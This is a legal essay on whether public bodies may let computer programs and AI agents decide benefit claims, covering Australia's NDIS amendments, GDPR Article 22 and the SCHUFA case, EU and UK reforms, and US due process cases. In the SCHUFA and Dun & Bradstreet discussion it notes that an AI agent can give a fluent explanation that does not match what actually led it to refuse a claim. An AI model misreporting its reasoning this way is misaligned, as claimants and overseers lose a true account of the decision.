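Australia has used deeming provisions for a quarter of a century, with little consistency. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) count 46 of them in legislation by 2024, added one by one, many without any safeguards. Legal authority to automate decisions also hasn't made public bodies open about using it. The information regulator examined the websites of 23 bodies with this authority and found that four disclosed using it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated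 decision-making*.

In 2023, the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). It said that people affected should have a clear path to review, that public bodies should explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation, and that outside experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easy the systems are to use (recommendation 17.2).

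No such framework existed three years later. The nearest thing is the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), advice from the government's legislative drafters to officials who want a new law. The March version says that a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs "express legislative authority". It warns that Senate committees will check whether a bill automates discretion, and whether the system would apply rigid criteria to cases that deserve individual attention. The bill must also nominate a natural person, "by position or title", with ultimate responsibility for the decision.

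This is almost exactly the statutory view, although the drafters note that their guidance is not official policy. They define automated decision-making broadly enough to include summaries and recommendations, but they insist on legal authority only where the system makes the decision. A public body can therefore avoid asking Parliament by keeping a person at the end of the process. The drafters' list of suitable nominees also includes, for a body with its own legal personality, "the entity itself", which is not a natural person.

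In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own on 7 September. *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes one standard for the whole of government: disclosure of where public bodies automate decisions, mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. Bills from individual members seldom become law without the government's support. But unlike 46 scattered clauses, hers would give every ministry a common set of duties to start from, instead of leaving each to negotiate its own.

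### The disability insurance amendments

Three weeks earlier, Parliament had taken the opposite approach with the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Parliament passed a large set of amendments on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed them the next day, as NDIS (2026) announced. Most concern eligibility, spending and fraud, but new sections 59B to 59E give the scheme's chief executive power to automate.

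Section 59B lets the chief executive arrange for computer programs to take administrative action, and treats the result as the chief executive's own. This resembles the Migration Act, but section 59B expressly includes exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues, of the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate inquiry that to their knowledge this was "unprecedented in Australian law".

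The government's defence is in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), written for the version of the bill that went to the Senate. Section 59D requires the chief executive to issue a "standard operating procedure" before a program makes any such judgement. It must list circumstances in which the judgement "must always be made" in a specified way, and those circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to detect. People handle all other cases. For example, the scheme may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived on time and in the right form. Satisfaction is legally a state of mind, but a computer can check whether a claim arrived on time by comparing two dates.

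This answer is better than the critics allowed, because much of what the Act calls judgement comes down to checks of that kind, but it does not cover every case. The heating grant office could issue a procedure under which it always refuses to waive debts less than a month old. The age of a debt is objective, yet the rule would reject Mr Novak's request without anyone reading about his wife. A court would ordinarily call that an unlawful failure to use discretion, but a statute can permit it. Whether section 59D does harm therefore depends on which circumstances the chief executive picks. Brennan and colleagues would generally limit automated discretion to outcomes that clearly benefit the person. They observe that the examples of automation in the original memorandum all involved rejecting claims.

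Section 59C limits the power to four listed provisions, most of them about payments. The scheme handles more than 660,000 claims a day, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing considers it impossible to do this by hand. At one minute each, the claims would occupy about 1,500 people full time, so processing them by hand would at least be expensive.

The section also lets the minister add any other provision of the Act by legislative instrument. If the provision involves judgement, the minister need only be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The department says that some systems are still being designed, and that it left out provisions it had not yet worked out how to automate. Brennan and colleagues reply that Parliament should wait until it can see the system. Their argument is stronger on the statutory view, because the reason for requiring legislation is that the legislature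 looks at each type of decision. Parliament does scrutinise the minister's instrument, but the minister first chooses what to automate.

The debate led the House of Representatives to add one further safeguard, a duty to publish each proposed operating procedure on the scheme's website seven days before the chief executive makes it, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Disability organisations therefore have a week to read it. As the department describes it, the duty is only to publish, with no requirement to consult anyone or answer objections, and Parliament cannot veto the procedure, although it can veto most delegated legislation.

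Accounts of the final law differ on whether it includes a right to have a person review automated decisions. Plan Partners' *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* (2026), from a company that manages participants' funding, lists this right among the amendments. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) does not, though it lists a new duty to notify people of debts and give them time to respond. Plan Partners may have meant the scheme's ordinary internal review, which the bill kept.

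The existing Act bars officials from reviewing decisions they were involved in making, and the chief executive counts as having made every decision the computer makes. Brennan and colleagues feared that this would block internal review. According to the memorandum, section 59B(6) avoids this by allowing the chief executive to review such decisions personally. Staff can probably review them too, because the Act's ban on delegation covers only powers over automation.

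A drawback of the same ban is that it makes mistakes harder to correct early. The chief executive may replace a computer's decision with a "correct or preferable" one, backdated if necessary, but may not delegate this power. An officer who spots an obvious error therefore cannot use it to fix the decision on the spot. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck in the chief executive's office, and point out that the chief executive does not have to consider a request.

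### Whether software can hold an office

All of these laws treat the machine's decision as somebody else's. Albania appeared to omit that step in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as minister for public procurement. Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders free of corruption.

Legally, Diella looked like a system that the prime minister answered for, rather than a minister. The presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, which only adult citizens are.

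A legislature could change this, because the law already gives powers to things that are not human, such as the public corporation that runs the NDIS. But a corporation acts through people whom a court can question and a government can dismiss, and it has money to pay compensation. Diella had no such people and no money. If it awarded a road contract to the wrong firm, the losing bidder would have to pursue Rama, the ministry or the engineers, and the software's title would not help the bidder.

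### What deeming secures

A deeming provision helps people like Mrs Ahmed because it tells them whose decision to challenge, and the office cannot reply, as the tax office did to Mr Pintarich, that nobody decided. But it does not ensure that the official who takes the blame has any real control over the decision. The head of the disability scheme is treated in law as making hundreds of thousands of decisions a day, and will have read almost none of them.

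*Carltona* treats an official's decision as the minister's, even though the minister has not read the file, and this fiction has worked tolerably for eighty years. Treating a machine's decision as a person's is also a fiction, but that alone is not a reason to reject it. The difference is that under *Carltona* an official considered the case and can explain why she refused it. With a fixed-rule program, the people who wrote the rule did the thinking in advance, so an investigator can at least find out what they had in mind. When an agent interprets guidance for one claimant, there may be no person who thought the decision through, either in advance or when the case was decided.

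Responsibility then has to rest on how the named official sets up and supervises the system. The NDIS amendments accordingly require the chief executive to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that programs do only what the chief executive could lawfully do. Those steps might include testing, audits or legal checks. Each annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that turned out to be wrong.

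But the computer's decisions stay valid even if nobody takes those steps or tells people that a computer decided. The department argues that participants could otherwise lose payments because of an administrative slip. That is reasonable for payments, but the rule also keeps refusals valid. Courts can still strike down a decision for other legal errors, but not because nobody tested the program. The annual report need only cover kinds of mistake, such as "claims wrongly rejected as late", so it may not show how many people each kind affected.

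Express authority does not guarantee a lawful system, either. Australian social security law had contained a deeming provision for years when Robodebt began, but permission for a computer to make a decision could not make lawful a debt calculation that the law did not support. Naming a person is also of little use if that person cannot change the result. Human assessors could not replace the results of an aged-care assessment tool, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

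The most criticised part of the Australian law may be the most useful for AI agents. Section 59D requires an operating procedure in which an official writes down and publishes how to make a judgement before any machine makes it. An agent working under such a procedure could collect Mrs Ahmed's tax records and add up her income. But it would have to stop at the lump sum, which no published rule covers, and pass the file to a caseworker.

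## The view that people are entitled to a human decision-maker, and Article 22 of the GDPR

A legislature could pass a law that lets an AI agent refuse Mr Novak's request for a waiver and treats the refusal as the minister's own. That would answer any objection about legal authority, but no person would have read his letter about his wife's illness. Some lawyers think he was entitled to have a person read it, because anyone affected by an important decision can insist that a person make it, or at least reconsider it.

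The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, whether for a ministry or a bank. The EU is rewriting it, and Britain has replaced its version with a looser one.

### Why it might matter that a person decides

The argument from dignity is clearest for risk scores. A model gives Mrs Ahmed a score of 0.83 because other claimants with similar files made mistakes. She may reasonably feel that the office has judged a group she resembles rather than her. The complaint is weaker against a program that checks her age and income, since those facts are her own. The same complaint also applies to a human caseworker who distrusts everyone from a certain street.

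Brennan-Marquez and Henderson give a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, anyone who judges others should also be someone who could be judged, as a juror might one day be a defendant. A caseworker will grow old and may need a heating grant herself, but an AI agent won't. This argument holds even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than she does. However, a well-paid official may never expect to be in Mr Novak's position either, and nobody thinks her decisions are void for that reason.

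Under an old legal principle, officials should hear people before acting against them. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), Cooper had started building a house, and the local board said he had not given the required notice. The statute let the board demolish the house and did not mention a hearing. The court still held that the board should have heard Cooper first, because he might have had an explanation.

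A fixed-rule program cannot take account of an explanation that doesn't fit the fields on its form. An AI agent can read the explanation and change its recommendation, so it might provide a hearing if a hearing requires only that the claimant's words can affect the result. Someone who wants a human decision-maker will reply that whoever hears the claimant must also be answerable for ignoring what the claimant said. I find it hard to see how an agent could be answerable for that, although the official who deployed it could be.

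Mercy raises a similar difficulty. Aristotle observed that general laws go wrong in cases their makers did not foresee, and that somebody has to correct them. An agent may notice that Mr Novak's case deserves an exception nobody listed, which fixed rules would not allow. But an agent that responds to sad letters will reward people who get another AI to write them. The office would soon have to decide how lenient the agent should be across thousands of requests, which would mean writing a policy again.

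The American law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human decisions can be biased and opaque too, and proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality. This is persuasive about Mrs Ahmed's income, because if a machine adds it up more accurately than a person, a right to a human decision makes her less likely to get her £300. It is less persuasive about Mr Novak's waiver, because there is no correct answer to calibrate a machine against.

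### From France to Brussels

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French plan, SAFARI, to link public bodies' files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. Article 2 of the law barred courts from basing any decision that assessed someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Administrative and private decisions of this kind could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results were used against them.

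The EU adopted a similar rule for all its members in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In 1992, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. But the rule covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision could fall outside it even if the official involved deferred to the computer every time. Lawyers have argued about this gap ever since.

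The directive also applied only to processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct, so it did not cover a program that compares Mrs Ahmed's age with 66. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, dropped this limit. Its wording covers ordinary rules programs as well as profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

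France relaxed its own law that year. A French public body may now fully automate a decision about an individual if the system uses no sensitive data, such as health records, and the letter announcing the decision says that an algorithm was involved. The body must control the system well enough to explain to the person in detail how it worked in her case. If she appeals to the administration, a machine alone cannot decide the appeal.

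The French Constitutional Council upheld these rules but ruled that a public body may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. A French court might object to the agent's decision in Mrs Ahmed's case for the same reason. Although an agent built on a fixed model does not rewrite itself, this one settled a rule that nobody in the office had approved when it chose between two passages of guidance.

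### When Article 22 applies

Suppose the Heating Grant Act were the law of an EU country. Mrs Ahmed could rely on Article 22 if the office had made a decision about her, the decision was based solely on automated processing, and it had a legal or similarly significant effect on her.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and a letter refusing a heating grant is just as clear a case. Internal steps are harder to classify. If a risk score only sends a claimant's file to an investigator, she may notice nothing, but if the office suspends her payments until the investigator is free, the score has affected her.

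The word "solely" is harder to interpret. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having a human make a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Lawyers call this meaningful human involvement. In practice, the reviewer also needs enough time.

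The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this strictly in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their review was much more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or how they reached their conclusions. An office that wants to rely on its caseworkers' review would therefore need records of what they did, and a log of clicks on "approve" may not be enough.

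The effect on Mrs Ahmed is easy to establish, because the guidelines list the denial of a social benefit, such as housing benefit, as a legal effect, and her £300 is the same kind of benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" matters mostly for private decisions, such as refusing someone a loan they had no legal right to.

### The exceptions, and what a public body owes

Article 22 allows such decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person has given explicit consent. The first case does not cover a heating grant, which is not a contract. Consent is doubtful too, because a pensioner who must accept an automated decision to get help with her heating has little choice. According to the GDPR's preamble, people are seldom free to refuse a public authority.

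That leaves authorisation by law, which requires the legislature to pass a provision that permits the automated decision and contains "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires a provision of the same general kind. So for most public bodies, Article 22 leads to the same conclusion as the statutory view, that they need the legislature's permission first.

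Article 22 also does not guarantee human intervention in every case. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a decision is authorised by law, that law must provide the safeguards, and Article 22 does not require it to include these three. A legislature could argue that a right of appeal to a tribunal was enough. Mrs Ahmed might therefore have a stronger right to human intervention at her bank than at the benefits office.

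Sensitive data get extra protection. Mr Novak's letter contains health information about his wife, and an agent can base its decision on that information only if she explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. Safeguards are required in either case. The rule could encourage an office to avoid these requirements by telling the agent to ignore medical details, even though they are the best reason for mercy in his case.

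### A prohibition, or a right to object?

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this forbids such decisions from the start or only lets people object to them. If it is a prohibition, an office with 400,000 claims must have legal authority before it switches the system on, whereas if it is a right to object, the office may automate every claim and deal with the few people who complain.

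The wording of Article 22 favours a right to object, and so does its place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, beside the right of access, which people have to exercise. But that reading makes the exceptions odd. An organisation would have little reason to ask for explicit consent to something it could do anyway until somebody objected. And a person who had consented would have a right to human intervention on request, which is about as much as someone who had not consented would get by objecting.

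The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the matter in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, ruling that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and that an organisation can breach it even if nobody individually invokes it.

### The credit score that was itself a decision

*SCHUFA* is better known for its interpretation of the word "decision". SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates the probability that a person will pay their debts and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and an outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank decided whether to lend.

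The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. On that basis, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank had counted as making a decision, OQ could have asked only the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would have had no duties under the rules on automated decisions.

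This partly addresses the Commission's 1992 concern, because having a human at the end of the process no longer guarantees that a decision falls outside Article 22. But the Court did not define "strongly", so organisations have to guess how often a person must depart from a score before the score stops being the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court considered what the organisation must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet suggested that CK might not pay. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the two sides disagreed about how much that covered.

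The Court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy. Austria could not have a general rule that gave trade secrets priority.

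An explanation of how different data would have changed the result works well for a numerical score but less well for an agent's decision. The office could truthfully tell Mrs Ahmed that she would have qualified with £200 less income, but her complaint is that the pension lump sum should not have counted as income. To contest the refusal, she has to know that there were two passages of guidance and the agent followed the harsher one. The Court's "actually applied" standard is hard to meet because an agent can give a fluent explanation that may not match what led it to refuse.

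### An agent whose advice officials nearly always follow

In most offices, an agent will probably prepare the file and recommend an outcome rather than send refusals by itself, and a caseworker will approve nearly all of its recommendations. Article 22 could still apply in two ways.

A court could follow *SCHUFA* and treat the recommendation as the decision, because the agent produces it without human help and the caseworker draws strongly on it. But the gap that concerned the Court is smaller here. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas the heating grant office runs the agent and employs the caseworker, so Mrs Ahmed already knows whom to ask. The office could argue that *SCHUFA* covers only scores that one organisation passes to another. The judgment's broad reading of "decision" weighs against this argument, though, and so does the risk that accepting it would lead offices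 to bring their scoring in-house to avoid the rule.

A court could instead accept that the caseworker makes the decision and ask whether her involvement was meaningful. I think this is the more natural approach within a single office. The court would then look at what she read, how long she had and whether she could disagree without getting into trouble.

The rate of agreement is some evidence of this, but an office can easily present it misleadingly. Suppose the agent recommends paying 360,000 claims and refusing 40,000. The caseworkers approve every payment and overturn 4,000 of the refusals. They have followed the agent in 99% of all cases but in only 90% of its recommended refusals. If they overturn just 400 refusals, those rates rise to 99.9% and 99%. The rate for refusals is the relevant one, because the German court's finding was about people with poor scores.

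The US Supreme Court accepted in *Consumers' Research* that even a 99% approval rate does not prove that nobody is checking. But the Court treated the power to reject a recommendation as enough, whereas under the European guidelines someone has to consider the case.

That is feasible if the office concentrates on refusals. One official who approved all 400,000 claims would have 15 seconds for each, but ten officials who looked only at the 40,000 proposed refusals would have about 25 minutes for each. Article 22's wording also covers automatic payments, so the office would still need a law authorising them, although few claimants are likely to sue over a grant they received. Experiments would have to test whether officials catch an agent's mistakes when they have 25 minutes per case.

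### The EU's attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposed wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. *Beyond Simplification*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

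That criticism is partly about tone, since "you may do this only if" and "you may not do this unless" allow the same decisions. The Commission's version also makes it clearer that the rule binds organisations whether or not anyone complains. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might read conditions on a permission less strictly.

The change to the contract exception is more substantial. The Commission wanted the exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by a machine alone. At present, a bank that says automation is necessary for its loans can face the objection that its staff could decide them, but that objection would fail under the new wording. EDRi fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The change would have little effect on benefits offices, which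 seldom rely on contracts, but it would considerably help a bank or insurer that wanted to use AI agents.

The proposal then went to the Council, where member governments negotiate under a presidency that changes every six months. Cyprus took over the presidency from Denmark in January 2026, and its draft of 20 February dropped the change to Article 22. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, records that several governments had asked for an amendment, and describes a new version that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

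The text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated on 21 May restores the wording "the right not to be subject to" an automated decision and keeps the safeguards for contract and consent. It moves the Commission's point about contracts to the preamble, which says that an organisation may automate a decision even though a human could also take it. The preamble adds that if several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive. This compares automated methods only with each other, so a bank would not have to ask whether a human decision-maker would be less intrusive.

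Barczentewicz (2026), who writes for a think tank that favours lighter regulation, regrets in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that this "most useful clarification" was dropped from the binding text. Barczentewicz reads the May version as keeping the prohibition that the Court of Justice recognised in *SCHUFA*. The draft also gave the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, the task of writing guidelines on the criteria for these decisions. The Board might finally have to define "draws strongly", with a figure or at least a description.

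The wording on Article 22 did not change in the next draft, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June. Ireland took over the presidency in July. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that ambassadors considered a revised package on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October. The May wording is good evidence of what the governments want from Article 22, but the mandate's exact words may differ because the package was revised further between June and October.

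*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Germany reportedly objected to the lack of an impact assessment and to the rules on cookies, so the vote is not evidence of disagreement over automated decisions.

Negotiations over the final law cannot start until the European Parliament adopts a position, which Rudl reports is due in February 2027. A joint draft from the two committees in charge largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the draft may change, since Rijo reports that members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. For now, the 2018 version of Article 22 still applies.

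### Britain's looser version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions. It can generally make them on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, provided it supplies safeguards.

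Article 22A defines a solely automated decision in law as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, so Mr Novak's letter about his wife would still cause difficulty. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular cases, so in principle they could declare that a brief check is enough.

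If Mrs Ahmed lived in Britain, data protection law would no longer require a specific law to authorise the agent before it could refuse her. After a refusal, though, she would be better protected in one respect than a claimant in the EU. Article 22C also covers decisions that are authorised by law, so the office would have to give her access to a human if she asked, whereas an EU legislature might choose another safeguard.

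Much depends on how many people ask for human review. If 2% of the 40,000 refused claimants do, the office needs staff to review 800 cases, and the other 39,200 refusals stand without anyone having looked at them. Some of those claimants will have understood the letter and agreed with it, while others will have just set it aside.

The new articles also add no power for the minister that the Heating Grant Act does not give. A British court could accept that the office has complied with data protection law and still hold, as the majority did in *Pintarich*, that nobody has made a decision.

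### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through the design of the system. It classes as high-risk AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), override its output and stop it. This responds to the Commission's worry in 1992 about the official. But the duty falls on those who build and use the system, and it does not entitle Mrs Ahmed to a human decision.

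Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person demand a clear explanation when an office makes a significant decision about them based on a high-risk system's output, if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the office cannot avoid the duty by adding a caseworker who clicks "approve".

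Barczentewicz reports that in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for this class of high-risk system, including Article 14, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter with an original start date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed chapter, so a claimant who relied on Article 86 today could expect a dispute over whether it applies yet.

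The company that sells a general-purpose agent may not have intended it to decide benefit claims. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use like this can itself become the "provider", the party responsible for meeting the design duties in Article 14. The heating grant office would then have to ensure that its caseworkers could oversee a model that another company trained and can update.

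## The view that procedure and audit matter more than who decides

Mrs Ahmed could be treated badly even if a human decided her claim. A caseworker might sign her refusal after 15 seconds and send a letter that gives no reasons. Another office might let an AI agent refuse claims, but only after testing it on thousands of old files. That office would tell her which pension payment put her over the limit, and an official would hear her objection before the refusal took effect. Some lawyers would choose the second office because they think a fair process and a tested system protect people better than a human signature.

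### What the US Constitution requires

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's property "without due process of law". In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments in New York City. The city's procedure for stopping payments already involved several people. A caseworker discussed her doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree with her. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official, in writing, to review the file. The recipient could get an oral hearing only after the payments had stopped.

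The Court ruled five to three that this was not enough for people who might be unable to buy food while they waited. Before ending anyone's benefits, the city had to give reasons and let the recipient speak and question hostile witnesses. Someone who had taken no part in the original decision had to decide the case on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the result. Human officials were already making these decisions in New York, but recipients lacked a fair chance to change the officials' minds.

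Six years later, the Court refused to extend this right to George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped on the strength of a questionnaire and medical reports. He could reply in writing beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. In *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that this was enough after weighing three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
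2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

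Both cases concerned people already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant like Mrs Ahmed has the same protection, although several appeals courts think so.

### What a further check is worth

Judges seldom put numbers into the *Mathews* test, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose that 2,000 of the agent's 40,000 proposed refusals are wrong. The office could pay caseworkers to review every refusal, which would take 25 minutes and cost £15 each time. If they catch 60% of the mistakes, the office spends £600,000 to prevent 1,200 wrongful refusals, or £500 each.

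Let *q* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *d* the share of those mistakes that the check catches, *h* the harm that each mistake does to the claimant, and *c* the cost of one check. The check is worth making if *q* × *d* × *h* is greater than *c*. Here, 0.05 × 0.6 × *h* must be greater than £15, so *h* must be more than £500. If a mistake costs a pensioner only her £300, the check isn't worth making. If she also turns off her heating and falls ill, the harm may be well above £500. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* had different outcomes largely because the justices thought *h* was much higher for someone on welfare. Brennan in effect objected that the majority had set it too low for Eldridge.

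The office can get more for its money by choosing what to check. Suppose half of the 2,000 mistakes happen because the agent counts pension lump sums as income, and all of these are among 4,000 refusals where the agent noted that the guidance was unclear. Checking only those 4,000 costs £60,000 and prevents 600 mistakes, at £100 each. Checking the other 36,000 costs £900 for each mistake prevented. It would be cheaper still for a tester to notice the lump-sum problem before the agent goes live. The office could then correct the guidance once and prevent all 1,000 of those mistakes for perhaps a few days' work.

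The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows *q* until somebody checks. In *Mathews*, the reversal rate for officials' decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions one counted. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw also objected in 1976 that the test neglects dignity. Mr Novak, for example, may want someone to hear about his wife's illness even if it makes no difference to the £300.

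### Citron, and three systems that went wrong

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, applied due process to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In one of her examples, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. Citron argued that programmers had changed the law without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs, and that claimants could not contest a rule they could not see.

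Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that a refusal letter could explain them. She also wanted public bodies to publish their code and test it against cases with known answers, before launch and regularly afterwards. She thought hearing officers should learn how computers go wrong, and should explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result.

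What she feared soon happened in Michigan. In October 2013 the state's unemployment office began using MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks, so someone who earned a full wage in January and lost the job in February could appear to have hidden earnings in March. It then sent the people it flagged a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Anyone who failed to reply within ten days could be found guilty of fraud and would have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. The state collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

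The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made with no human involved and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review found error rates of 85% for 40,195 fully automatic findings and 44% for another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have reduced the errors, or they may have received different cases, but nearly half of the findings they took part in were still wrong. Notices that reached people would have prevented some of this harm, and a trial on a few hundred old claims would probably have exposed the averaging error.

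One of the accused workers, Grant Bauserman, sued in 2015. Seven years later, in 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, four to three, that he and others could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state settled for $20 million.

In Idaho, a formula set the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union forced it to. The designers had thrown out about two-thirds of their records because of errors and gaps, and built the formula on the rest. In *K.W. v Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the formula's arbitrary results violated due process.

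Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, but in 2016 it gave that decision to an algorithm. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* describes an amputee who lost hours of care for having no "foot problems". Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. A nurse still visited and filled in the form but could no longer change the number of hours. Lawyers for the patients found that the software company had miscoded some conditions, including cerebral palsy. A state judge stopped the scheme in 2018 because Arkansas had not properly consulted the public before adopting it.

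These cases support Citron's diagnosis better than they support the view that it doesn't matter who decides. Disclosure in court exposed the bad data in Idaho and the bad code in Arkansas, where having a nurse present had not protected anyone. But Dobbs got 56 hours when a nurse had real discretion, so she might reasonably have wanted the nurse back as well as better software.

### Caputo's proposals

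Citron was writing about programs whose rules somebody could read. A public body that uses an AI agent has to test and disclose something other than readable rules, and Nicholas Caputo has proposed what that might be.

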